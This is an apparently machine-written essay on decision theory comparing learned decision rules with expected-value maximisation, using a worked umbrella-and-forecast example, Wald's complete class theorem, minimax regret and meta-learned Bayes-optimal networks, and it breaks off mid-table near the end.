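# Learned decision rules and expected-value maximisation: when a direct mapping from evidence to action suffices, and what it loses

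## Calculating expected value and applying a learned rule

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. Its standard answer is expected-value maximisation. The agent works out how probable each possible state of the world is given the evidence, uses those probabilities to average the value of each action over the states, and takes the action with the highest average. But agents often choose without this calculation. A driver who brakes when the lights ahead turn red, for example, applies a rule learned from experience. Machine learning produces many such rules by adjusting a function until it maps the evidence in past cases to good actions.

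The two methods pick exactly the same actions under some conditions, but under others the rule fails badly, typically because a hidden cause affected both the actions and the outcomes in the past data. Even when a rule always chooses well, nobody can read the beliefs and the values behind it separately, which matters once one of them has to change.

### Definitions

The *evidence* $x$ is whatever the agent has observed before it chooses. The *state* $s$ is the relevant fact that the agent does not know, and the *action* $a$ is what it does. The *utility* $u(a,s)$ is a number for how good it is to have taken action $a$ when the state is $s$. (Statisticians often count losses instead, which are utilities with the sign flipped.)

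Before the evidence arrives, the agent gives each state a probability $P(s)$, the *prior*. It also needs $P(x \mid s)$, the probability of seeing this evidence in each state. Bayes' theorem combines them into the *posterior*, the probability of the state once the evidence is in:

$$P(s \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(x \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

The expected utility of an action is its utility averaged over the states with these weights, and the agent takes the action for which the result is highest:

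$$EU(a \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,u(a,s)$$

This version assumes that the action doesn't affect the state. If it does, the probabilities have to depend on the action too. Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, consider a farmer choosing seed and fertiliser for barley. They use the probability of each state given both the farmer's observations and the farmer's action, because the unknowns include the yield.

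A *decision rule*, or policy, is a function $\delta$ that assigns an action $\delta(x)$ to every possible piece of evidence $x$. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, allowed any mapping from data to actions, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recounts. So "always do the same thing" and "do the full expected-utility calculation and act on the answer" are both decision rules. A *learned rule* is a decision rule that an algorithm has fitted to data and that outputs actions without separately stated probabilities and utilities.

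To score a rule, average its utility over both the states and the evidence that each state might produce:

$$V(\delta) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_x P(x \mid s)\,u(\delta(x), s)$$

The rule with the highest score is *Bayes-optimal* for that prior and utility function. The *regret* of any other rule is the utility lost by following it instead of the best available rule.

### One umbrella, four rules

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecast is right 80% of the time whether the day turns out wet or dry. Carrying an umbrella costs 1 and keeps its owner completely dry. Getting wet costs 4. (Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, has an umbrella example in which carrying costs nothing. There one might as well always carry, so the forecast is useless.)

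Out of 100 typical days, 30 are wet and 70 are dry. Rain is forecast on 24 of the wet days and 14 of the dry days. That makes 38 rain forecasts, of which 24 are right, so the posterior probability of rain after a rain forecast is 24/38, or about 0.63. The other 62 forecasts are dry, and 6 of them are wrong, so the posterior probability of rain after a dry forecast is 6/62, or about 0.10.

Carrying the umbrella has a loss of 1 in any weather, and leaving it at home has an expected loss of 4 times the probability of rain. Carrying is therefore better whenever that probability exceeds 0.25. The expected loss from leaving it is 2.53 after a rain forecast and 0.39 after a dry one, so carrying is better after a rain forecast and leaving it is better after a dry one.

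The threshold of 0.25 depends only on the losses, and other losses can put the threshold far from one half. In a medical example in Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, missing a cancer has a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. With those losses, it is right to act on a diagnosis of cancer whenever its probability exceeds 1 in 1,001.

Now drop the probabilities and just look at rules. With two possible forecasts and two actions there are only four:

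| Rule | After a rain forecast | After a dry forecast | Average cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | carry | leave | 0.62 | 0 |
| Always carry | carry | carry | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Never carry | leave | leave | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| Do the opposite | leave | carry | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Following the forecast means carrying the umbrella on 38 mornings out of 100, for a loss of 38, and getting soaked on the 6 wet days the forecast missed, for a loss of 24. The total loss is 62, or 0.62 per morning. Doing the opposite means carrying the umbrella on 62 mornings and getting soaked on 24, for a total loss of 62 plus 96, or 1.58 per morning.

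The rule with the lowest average loss gives the same actions as the calculation. Someone with a long enough record of forecasts and weather could have found it by adding up the losses each of the four rules would have produced, without working out a posterior. This agreement doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) states the general result that a rule has the lowest average loss exactly when it picks the action with the lowest posterior expected loss for almost every observation.

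Some papers measure regret against a stricter standard. *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (2026) compares each rule with the best action in the true state. Here, that means comparing it with a clairvoyant who carries only on the 30 wet days and has an average loss of 0.30. Following the forecast has a regret of 0.32 by this standard, because the forecast is imperfect. Every other rule's regret rises by the same 0.32, so the ranking doesn't change. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also uses a comparator that knows the true state, but limits it to a set of feasible rules, which matters when cost or regulation excludes some rules.

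### Rules, value predictors and planners

People use "learned policy" loosely for at least three designs, and the umbrella is simple enough to show what each one has to store.

A pure evidence-to-action rule stores two entries: carry the umbrella if the forecast is rain, and leave it if the forecast is dry. In classification, Bishop calls such a function a discriminant function, and he notes in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* that in this approach "probabilities play no role". The counterpart in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, is the policy-based method, which Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning* as adjusting the policy's parameters directly to raise the expected reward.

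A value predictor stores four numbers and picks the action with the higher number for the current forecast. After a rain forecast, carrying is worth −1 and leaving −2.53; after a dry forecast, they are worth −1 and −0.39. Q-learning, a standard value-based method, chooses this way using estimates of the total future reward from each action. This closely resembles expected-value maximisation, and if the estimates are accurate, the numbers are expected utilities. But −2.53 combines a 63% chance of rain with a loss of 4 for getting wet. An 84% chance and a loss of 3 would give the same figure, and the predictor stores nothing that distinguishes the two cases. It therefore still counts as a learned rule in the sense defined above.

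A planner stores a *world model*, an estimate of how the environment responds to each action, and keeps the utilities separate from it. In the umbrella example, it stores the 30%, the 80% and the two losses, and calculates the expected value of each action every morning. Model-based reinforcement learning does this over many steps. The system estimates how actions lead to new states and rewards, then searches for a good course of action. The equivalent for one-off decisions is the *plug-in method*. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe its two stages in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, first estimating the probability of each outcome given the evidence and then choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss under that estimate. They contrast this with learning the map from evidence to decision in a single stage.

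Real systems mix these designs. Actor-critic methods, as *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) explains, train a policy and a value estimate together. Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the design, at least in a problem this small. A neighbour who watched the front door every morning would see the umbrella taken out on the same days under all three designs.

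### Umbrellas and rain dances

Carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, so a commuter deciding whether to take one needs to know how likely rain is. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares this decision with that of a policymaker in a drought, who needs to know whether a rain dance would cause rain before deciding whether to pay for one.

They make the distinction exact by asking how the payoff changes with the choice. In the notation used here (and treating action and state as quantities that can vary smoothly), it splits in two:

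$$\frac{du}{da} = \frac{\partial u}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial u}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

The term $\partial u/\partial a$ is the direct effect of the choice on the payoff, with the state held fixed. Its size depends on the state (an umbrella is very useful in a downpour and a nuisance in sunshine), so estimating it requires predicting the state. The product on the right is the effect of the choice through the state, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. The product is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. The direct effect is zero for a rain dance, because its only value is in the rain it might bring. Many decisions involve both effects.

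Kleinberg and colleagues' real case is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. The operation is painful and its benefits come over the following years, so it is wasted on a patient who dies soon afterwards. They fitted a model to 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. About 4% of all the patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused some of them, which would have reintroduced the causal term. The argument also holds only if the riskiest patients are not the ones who gain most from a new joint. They checked this only indirectly, by showing that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

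Treating a rain dance as an umbrella is an easy mistake to make. An American scheme gave compulsory re-employment services to the claimants with the longest predicted spells on unemployment benefit. Liu and colleagues discuss an evaluation which found that predicted duration was in general unrelated to how much the services helped. The prediction model was a good one, better than its predecessors in other states, but it answered the commuter's question when the scheme's efficiency turned on the policymaker's. (One might still want to help the worst-off first. That is a decision about values, and a better forecast does not make it.)

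For choices of the rain-dance kind, the agent needs the probability of the state under an *intervention*, written $do(a)$, in which someone sets the action to $a$ from outside, so that it carries no information about its usual causes. $P(s \mid do(a), x)$ can differ from $P(s \mid a, x)$, which is how often $s$ occurs among the cases where $a$ happened to occur. For example, people who carry umbrellas see more rain than people who don't, but handing out umbrellas doesn't cause rain. Dawid describes this as a difference between regimes. Data usually come from a regime in which some outside source picks the treatment, whereas the decision-maker wants to compare regimes in which someone imposes it. Using the data for that comparison requires assuming that the outcome, given the treatment, has the same distribution however the treatment came about, and Dawid warns that this is often hard to justify.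 Philosophers disagree about which probability a rational agent should use for its own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the causal theory by its requirement that an option's probabilities depend on it causally, and not merely as evidence.

### What the rule learns from

The difficulty of learning a good rule depends heavily on what the records contain. The easiest case is the diary of forecasts and weather, where the learner has *known utilities for every action*. The diary doesn't need to record whether anyone carried an umbrella, because the weather would have been the same either way. Since the learner knows the utility of each action in each kind of weather, it can score both actions on every past morning, and therefore all four rules. Umbrella-type problems tend to supply data like this, but rain-dance problems can't, because the state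 that would have followed the other action never occurred.

Another diary might hold only the forecasts and *an expert's actions*, say those of a sensible neighbour. The learner then fits a function from forecast to action, which is usually called imitation learning. This requires no utilities and no record of the weather, which helps when nobody can write the utilities down. But the learner also copies the neighbour's mistakes, and a subtler problem arises if the neighbour also looked at the sky, which the diary doesn't record.

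*Logged data* are records of past evidence, actions and outcomes, showing only the outcome of the action taken. Hospital files are the standard example. Liu and colleagues describe a physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug. A patient's file shows how the patient did with the drug or without it, but never both. The learner has to estimate the missing outcome from other patients, which requires assumptions. One is overlap, meaning that for every kind of patient on record, each action had some chance of being taken. If doctors never gave the drug to people over 80, the files don't show how it affects them. Another is *ignorability*, meaning that, given the recorded evidence, past actions were unrelated to what would have happened under each action.

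Ignorability fails when there is an unrecorded *confounder*, a variable that influences both the action taken and the outcome. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks frail and withhold a harsh drug for that reason, without recording the frailty. Because frail patients do worse anyway, the drug appears in the records to go with good outcomes, and a rule fitted to those records will recommend it too freely. If the doctor had recorded the frailty, the learner could have avoided this error by comparing frail patients with each other. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge who reacts to a defendant's demeanour, which no court database contains. More records of the same kind don't help, because they all omit the confounder.

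With *its own trials*, the learner picks the action itself and sees what follows. Murphy's examples include a website choosing which advert to show and a clinical trial choosing a treatment for each patient. The learner still doesn't see the outcomes of the other actions, but it chooses using only the recorded evidence and perhaps a random draw. No unrecorded frailty can therefore have influenced the choice, and ignorability holds by construction. However, the learner has to try actions that look worse. A simple ε-greedy policy takes the action that currently looks best most of the time and picks at random otherwise. With two actions and a 10% rate of random picks, it still takes the apparently inferior one 5% of the time. This does little harm with adverts or umbrellas but can do great harm to patients, which is a large part of why people try to learn from logged data.

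## Why a rule can match the calculation in principle

Following the forecast had the lowest average loss of the four umbrella rules and agreed with the calculation every morning. A short proof shows why these two properties always occur together and which assumptions the result requires.

### The proof

The score $V(\delta)$ of a whole rule, as defined earlier, adds up the utilities $u(\delta(x), s)$ with weights $P(s)\,P(x \mid s)$. Each weight is the probability that state $s$ and evidence $x$ occur together. By Bayes' theorem it equals $P(x)\,P(s \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often $x$ turns up overall. Substitute this, and sum over the states before summing over the evidence:

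$$V(\delta) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,u(\delta(x), s) = \sum_x P(x)\,EU(\delta(x) \mid x)$$

The score is now a sum with one term for each piece of evidence. The term for $x$ depends on the rule only through the action $\delta(x)$, and its weight $P(x)$ is never negative. Choosing the action with the highest posterior expected utility for each $x$, as the calculation does, therefore maximises each term and so the whole sum. If several actions tie for the highest, the best rule can choose any of them, and if $x$ never occurs, it can choose any action. In the umbrella example the two terms are 0.38 × 1 and 0.62 × 0.39, which add up to the loss of 0.62 found earlier.

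Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves the same result for losses and remarks that it "converts an apparently intractable problem into a simple one". Ten yes-or-no observations have 1,024 possible combinations of results. With two actions to choose from, the number of possible rules has 309 digits, but the best rule can be found with 1,024 separate comparisons, one for each combination.

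The result holds even if the rule contains none of the steps in the proof. Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that some rules first draw a conclusion about the state and then act on it, while others act without drawing one.

### What the proof assumes

The proof uses the same prior for every piece of evidence. Suppose a commuter instead varies the prior with the forecast. When the forecast is rain, the commuter starts from a 5% chance of rain, so the posterior is 17% and leaving the umbrella at home is better. When the forecast is dry, the commuter starts from 60%, so the posterior is 27% and carrying the umbrella is better. Each morning's arithmetic is correct, but the commuter does the opposite of what the forecast suggests, which is the worst of the four rules.

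A match also requires a single utility function, and everything the utility depends on has to appear in the evidence or the state. Suppose the loss from getting wet is 12 instead of 4 on the day of a job interview. The calculation then gives an expected loss of 1.16 for leaving the umbrella after a dry forecast, so carrying it is better. Someone following a rule whose only input is the forecast would still leave it at home.

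The terms separate only if the choice for one piece of evidence leaves all the other choices open. Manski includes this condition in his statement of the equivalence by requiring the set of rules to be unconstrained. If the umbrella must stay either in the commuter's bag or in the cupboard, the only available rules are "always carry" and "never carry". Always carrying is then best, at 1.00 against 1.20 for never carrying, even though it is the wrong action after a dry forecast. $P(x)$ also matters under such a constraint. It doesn't affect the best action for $x$ when the action for each piece of evidence can be chosen separately, but the best constrained rule may get common cases right at the expense of rare ones. Anyone who fits a function of limited size faces the same compromise.

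If the action can affect the state, the proof still works with $P(s \mid do(a), x)$ in place of $P(s \mid x)$, as long as the action chosen for one piece of evidence doesn't change what happens under another. The proof fails if other people can predict the rule and react to it, because the probabilities then change with the rule.

Since the two methods agree, scoring whole rules may seem unnecessary. The Bayesian statistician James Berger, whom Manski quotes, finds it "rather bizarre" to average over evidence that might have arrived when the actual evidence is already available. Manski has two replies. First, some decisions, such as how to design an experiment, come before the data exist, so there is nothing yet to condition on. Second, the calculation needs a prior that the decision-maker finds credible, and there often isn't one. The first reply applies well to learned rules, because someone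 has to choose the rule before the next case arrives.

### Admissible rules

Without a credible prior, one can still compare rules state by state. Write $L(a,s)$ for the loss from action $a$ in state $s$. The expected loss of a rule in that state is

$$R(\delta, s) = \sum_x P(x \mid s)\,L(\delta(x), s)$$

On a wet day, for instance, the forecast is right with probability 0.8, so following it gives an average loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6.

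| Rule | Expected cost on a wet day | Expected cost on a dry day | Lowest average cost if the chance of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1.0 | 1.0 | above 4/7 (57%) |
| Follow the forecast | 1.6 | 0.2 | between 1/13 (8%) and 4/7 |
| Never carry | 4.0 | 0.0 | below 1/13 |
| Do the opposite | 3.4 | 0.8 | (no value) |

One rule *dominates* another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Following the forecast dominates doing the opposite. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it, including rules that choose at random among the others. The three umbrella rules other than doing the opposite of the forecast are all admissible.

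They are also the three that are best for some chance of rain, and Abraham Wald found that this is no coincidence. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed under weak conditions that for every rule outside the Bayes-optimal ones there is a Bayes-optimal rule whose expected loss is no higher in any state. Rougier gives a sharper version for finite problems, under the name of Wald's complete class theorem. It can be put like this:

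*Fix the loss function and the probabilities $P(x \mid s)$, and let there be finitely many states, pieces of evidence and actions. Then a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.*

(Rougier requires only the number of states to be finite. With infinitely many actions, however, some admissible rules can be Bayes-optimal only for priors that give some state a probability of zero.)

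For one half of the proof, suppose a rule is Bayes-optimal for a positive prior. No other rule can dominate it, because a dominating rule would have a lower average loss under that prior, and the Bayes-optimal rule already has the lowest possible.

Rougier illustrates the other half with a two-state picture. Each rule is a point, with its loss on dry days on the horizontal axis and its loss on wet days on the vertical axis. Choosing at random between two rules gives the points on the straight line between them, so the available rules fill a solid shape, and the admissible ones lie along its lower-left edge. Rules with the same average loss under a given prior lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the prior. If that line moves in from the lower left, the point where it first touches the shape is Bayes-optimal for that prior. As the chance of rain rises from almost 0 to almost 1, the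 line tilts and the point of contact moves along the whole edge. The optimal rule changes from never carrying to following the forecast at 1/13, and then to always carrying at 4/7.

The theorem is informative only if the loss function is fixed first. People sometimes state it as "every admissible rule maximises expected utility for some prior and some utility function", which is trivially true, because every rule, even a dominated one, is Bayes-optimal for an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes.

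### How little admissibility requires

Always carrying an umbrella and never carrying one both ignore the forecast, and both are admissible. Even if the forecast were right 99% of the time, never carrying one would still be Bayes-optimal for anyone who put the chance of rain below 1 in 298. Someone with a dogmatic prior, certain or nearly certain that it will stay dry, would not make a better decision by using the forecast.

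Ignoring the data isn't always a mistake. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, note that if the true probability of a yes-or-no outcome were known, the optimal predictor would give the same answer whatever the data. But someone who is merely convinced they know the probability can follow the same rule as someone who does know it, and admissibility doesn't distinguish between them. So showing that a rule matches the calculation for *some* prior establishes much less than showing that it matches for a reasonable one.

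Admissibility becomes an even weaker requirement as the list of states grows. Suppose the forecasting service might have swapped its labels, which would make its forecasts wrong 80% of the time. Doing the opposite of the forecast is the best rule for someone who is nearly sure this has happened and otherwise expects rain on 30% of days. Adding this one far-fetched possibility is therefore enough to make the worst of the four rules admissible.

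An admissible rule doesn't always beat an inadmissible one, as Rougier warns. Always carrying an umbrella is admissible, and doing the opposite of the forecast is not. But where it rains on 5% of days and the labels are in order, doing the opposite of the forecast has an average loss of 0.93 per morning, compared with 1.00 for always carrying. If a rule is inadmissible, some other rule dominates it, but we may not know which. Rougier's real example is maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameter value that makes the data most probable. It is inadmissible in some standard problems under squared-error loss, but it remains the main method of point estimation in large areas of applied statistics. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will find a good rule.

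The theorem also starts from a loss function, so it can't show that an agent must have one. *There are no coherence theorems* makes this objection to a common argument in AI safety, that advanced systems will act as expected-utility maximisers because anything else would lead them into dominated choices. The essay's example is someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. They aren't indifferent, because the dollar would then have broken the tie. No single scale of utility can represent such preferences, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The essay argues that this person can still avoid dominated choices by never taking an option worse than one they have already turned down. The objection seems right against using the theorem to prove that agents will have utilities, but the theorem still applies to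 problems like the umbrella, where the losses are given.

### Choosing between admissible rules without a prior

Wald suggested that a decision-maker with no prior use minimax, which means choosing the rule whose largest expected loss across the states is smallest. In the umbrella example, that rule is to always carry the umbrella, and its largest expected loss is 1.0. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) shows that people who decide in Wald's way always choose as if they were maximising subjective expected utility, even if they use minimax and have no such preferences. The minimax commuter behaves like someone who thinks the chance of rain is above 57%. The commuter also ignores the forecast, the kind of behaviour that led the statistician Leonard Savage to call the criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951.

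Manski prefers to look at the largest regret, measured in each state against the best action for that state. Following the forecast costs 0.6 more than necessary on a wet day and 0.2 more on a dry one, so its largest regret is 0.6. The figure is 1.0 for always carrying and 3.0 for never carrying. On this criterion the forecast gets used. (Following it five times in seven, at random, and carrying regardless the other two brings the largest regret down to 0.43.)

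He applies the idea to a trial that gives each of two treatments to 145 patients. One rule adopts whichever treatment had the higher success rate. Another runs a conventional significance test at the 5% level and adopts the favoured treatment only if the result is significant. In the worst case over all possible pairs of true success rates, the simple rule loses 0.01 in the probability of success and the test loses 0.05. The simple rule therefore has a performance guarantee even though it uses no prior or posterior.

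Dominitz and Manski want machine learning to adopt the same standard. Researchers usually score a predictor on data held back from training. Dominitz and Manski would instead evaluate the whole procedure over all the training samples it might have received and all the populations it might have to predict, including ones unlike the training population. They concede that this often takes a lot of computation.

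Somebody also has to decide which states count as possible. If the list includes swapped labels, the largest regret from following the forecast rises to 2.4, and always carrying becomes the best of the four rules. The criterion treats a far-fetched state the same as a likely one, so although it needs no prior, its result depends heavily on which states are included.

### Acting as if, and really maximising

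Even if a learned rule always gives the Bayes-optimal action, it is disputed whether the rule maximises expected utility or only acts as if it did. According to *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015), philosophers typically regard probabilities and utilities as psychologically real, whereas economists typically regard them as representations of an agent's preferences. On the economists' reading, a rule that always makes the right choices fully satisfies the theory.

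Representation theorems support that reading. They show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, those preferences maximise expected utility for some probability function and some utility function. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using these theorems to test language models. In many small investment problems, the model divides a budget between assets that pay out in different states. The tester then checks whether a single prior and a single utility function with diminishing returns could explain all the choices. The test requires neither correct answers nor access to the inside of the model. Passing would show only that such a prior and utility function exist, and Andrews warns that "both could be terrible".

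Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that representing something as a maximiser doesn't make it one, just as a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one. Suppose a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, and these no longer describe his mind. A defender could reply that such a mind is impossible because preferences can't vary independently of beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an extra psychological assumption, and a doubtful one, because many people who know that cockroaches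 are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

Andrews cites work by Yamin and colleagues, who asked language models for their probabilities in decision tasks and found that these probabilities didn't fully account for the models' choices. Even if some set of beliefs would explain what a model does, those may not be the beliefs it reports.

The as-if reading has a more basic problem for a small learned rule, because many different beliefs fit the same behaviour. Even with the losses and the forecast's accuracy fixed, following the forecast is optimal for any chance of rain between 8% and 57%. Savage's representation theorem determines the probabilities only because it assumes preferences over every conceivable comparison, and a rule for one recurring problem covers very few of them. *Realism and representations in decision theory* adds that some theories that determine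 the same preferences are not psychologically equivalent, so even a complete set of preferences may not determine the beliefs.

Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing agents, but that normative decision theory needs the behavioural one. It seems sensible to let the purpose decide for learned rules too. We can check whether a rule chooses well on familiar cases without assuming that it contains real beliefs, but to predict what it will do after the losses change, we need to know how it works.

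### A standard and a procedure

Moral philosophers have had a related argument about act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no alternative would produce more good. Critics complained that nobody could work this out before every act. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had failed to distinguish an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. A theory can be correct about what makes acts right even if it is useless as a decision procedure. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, describes indirect utilitarianism, which builds in this distinction. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules.

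The distinction applies to learned rules. A designer can use expected value as the standard for scoring a rule, and the rule is the procedure that selects actions. As proved above, a procedure can meet this standard perfectly without calculating expected value.

A standard based on the good an act actually produces applies whatever the agent believes, but expected value is relative to a probability distribution. An umbrella rule with two entries, "carry" and "leave", doesn't contain one, so the designer has to supply it or take it from the frequencies in the data. Following the forecast maximises expected value in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Where it rains on 5% of days, the same rule has an expected loss of 0.27 per morning, compared with 0.20 for never carrying an umbrella.

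## Training a rule to give Bayes-optimal actions

With two forecasts and two actions, anyone can find the best umbrella rule by adding up the losses of all four candidates. When there are too many rules to list, a designer can train a neural network instead, which is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. The designer needs a utility function, a prior and a way to simulate evidence. Training then repeats five steps:

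1. Draw a state $s$ from the prior $P(s)$.
2. Draw evidence $x$ from $P(x \mid s)$.
3. Show the network $x$, but not $s$, and let it choose an action.
4. Score the action with the true utility $u(a,s)$.
5. Change the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the score.

None of these steps uses Bayes' theorem. The designer only simulates evidence from states, and never has to calculate the probability of a state given the evidence.

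### How the posterior gets in

Suppose an untrained network carries the umbrella with probability $q$ after a rain forecast. On a wet day its expected loss is $q + 4(1-q)$, which falls by 3 for each unit that $q$ rises. On a dry day its expected loss is $q$, which rises by 1. A dry day after a rain forecast therefore pushes the network towards the wrong action. But rain follows 24 of every 38 rain forecasts, so the average push towards carrying the umbrella is (24 × 3 − 14 × 1)/38 = 1.53. After a dry forecast it is (6 × 3 − 56 × 1)/62 = −0.61, which favours leaving the umbrella at home. With enough training, the network learns to follow the forecast.

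These two numbers are the differences in posterior expected loss between leaving and carrying, 2.53 − 1 and 0.39 − 1. Nobody had to calculate a posterior, because among the simulated days with a given forecast, wet and dry days occur in the proportions that Bayes' theorem gives. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the samples as already filtered by Bayes' rule before the network learns from them.

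The same reasoning holds for any problem. Over $N$ simulated cases, the average score of a rule approaches the score $V(\delta)$ from the earlier proof:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u(\delta(x_i), s_i) \;\longrightarrow\; V(\delta)$$

By that proof, a rule that reaches the maximum gives the same actions as the calculation with the simulator's prior and utility function, for every $x$ with positive probability in training.

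This is *amortisation*: the designer does the heavy computation once, during training, and afterwards uses a fast function in its place. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) uses it to model people in experiments on perception and movement, such as shooting a hockey puck at a target. The person sees the target imprecisely and moves imprecisely, and for most cost functions no formula gives the best aim. Earlier work first computed optimal actions numerically, then trained networks on them. Straub and colleagues instead used the cost of the outcome as the training signal. They drew states directly from the posterior for each measurement, which leads to the same rule when such draws are available. Their network had four small hidden layers, and its 500,000 training steps took ten minutes.

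The network also received the parameters of the prior, the noise and the cost function as inputs, so it learned the best action for a family of decision problems. A similar network for deciding whether to take an umbrella would take the chance of rain as a second input and learn when to switch from one rule to another.

### Four conditions

The result depends on *coverage*, because each piece of evidence contributes to the weight updates in proportion to how often it comes up. If the forecasting service issued a hail warning on one simulated day in a million, training would barely affect the network's response to hail, which would depend instead on how the network generalised from rain.

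It also needs *capacity*, meaning that the network must be able to represent the best rule. *Optimisation* must then find that rule. Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training reaches the minimum of the loss, and say that the shape of the loss surface, the optimiser and the size of the memory, among other things, can prevent it.

Finally, *deployment* has to resemble training. A network trained in a place where it rains on 30% of days will still follow the forecast in a place where it rains on 5%, although never carrying an umbrella is better there. Giving it the local chance of rain as an input solves this only if someone knows the figure. Otherwise the network has to estimate it from experience.

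### Rules that learn within a task

To train a network that can do so, the designer draws a new town for each training episode, with its own chance of rain, and simulates a run of days there. The network has a memory, which the designer resets at the start of each episode. It acts day after day, the losses add up, and only then do the weights change. After training the weights stay fixed, and everything the network learns about a new town it stores in its memory. Ortega and colleagues call this memory-based meta-learning. (When the memory is simply the record of past events in the network's input, researchers call it in-context learning.)

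Their simplest example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. After $n$ tosses with $n_H$ heads, the Bayesian probability that the next toss comes up heads is

$$\frac{n_H + 1}{n + 2}$$

which is 3/5 after two heads and a tail. The order of the tosses makes no difference. The two counts are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything in the evidence that bears on the unknown state. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, with 20 memory cells, on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states, the states formed a lattice strikingly like the table of possible counts. Nobody had told the network to count. But training never revealed which coin was in play, so earlier tosses were the only means of predicting later ones.

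A rule that chooses actions may also need to explore. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. Trying an unfamiliar option may reduce reward now but provide information that increases it later. If the designer scores the total reward over the whole episode, the score includes these later benefits, and the Bayes-optimal policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile for the given prior and number of rounds.

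Capacity becomes a more serious limit here because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The problem stays manageable only if many histories require the same response, as they do with the coin.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory early on in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 small problems with known exact solutions. Ten were prediction problems and four involved two slot machines, and each lasted 20 steps. They trained recurrent networks ten times on each problem and compared them with the exact Bayesian agents on 500 episodes. They compared predicted probabilities in the prediction problems, and rewards in the slot machine problems, where several policies can be equally good. By these measures the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the exact agents, and training runs with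 different starting weights converged on the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the two agents' internal states. They fitted a map from the memory states of one agent to those of the other, and checked whether the mapped state produced the right output. Mapping from the network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but the reverse often failed, apparently because the network stores more information than it needs. They explain that the Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while the network may be in two different states, so no single network state corresponds to the Bayesian one.

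Part of this comparison is weak evidence, however, because with the slot machines even the memory states of untrained networks matched well. This is probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. The agreement in outputs is better evidence. Mikulik and colleagues had to choose problems small enough to solve exactly, and they warn that the network may be unable to reach the best policy in harder ones.

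### What the training target leaves out

So far the network has learned from utilities, but often a designer has only labels that mark which action was best. Suppose the evidence leaves a 60% chance that action A is better by 1 unit and a 40% chance that action B is better by 10. B's expected value is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units, so a network trained on utilities would choose B.

A network trained on labels usually learns by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ that it gave to the correct label. Its expected loss for evidence $x$ is

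$$-\sum_a P(a \text{ is best} \mid x)\,\log \pi(a \mid x)$$

which is lowest when $\pi(a \mid x)$ equals $P(a \text{ is best} \mid x)$. A perfectly trained network would therefore give A 0.6 and B 0.4. Both probabilities are correct, but they contain nothing about the sizes of the two advantages, and anyone who takes the most probable label will choose A.

| Choice | Average shortfall from the better action |
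|---|---|
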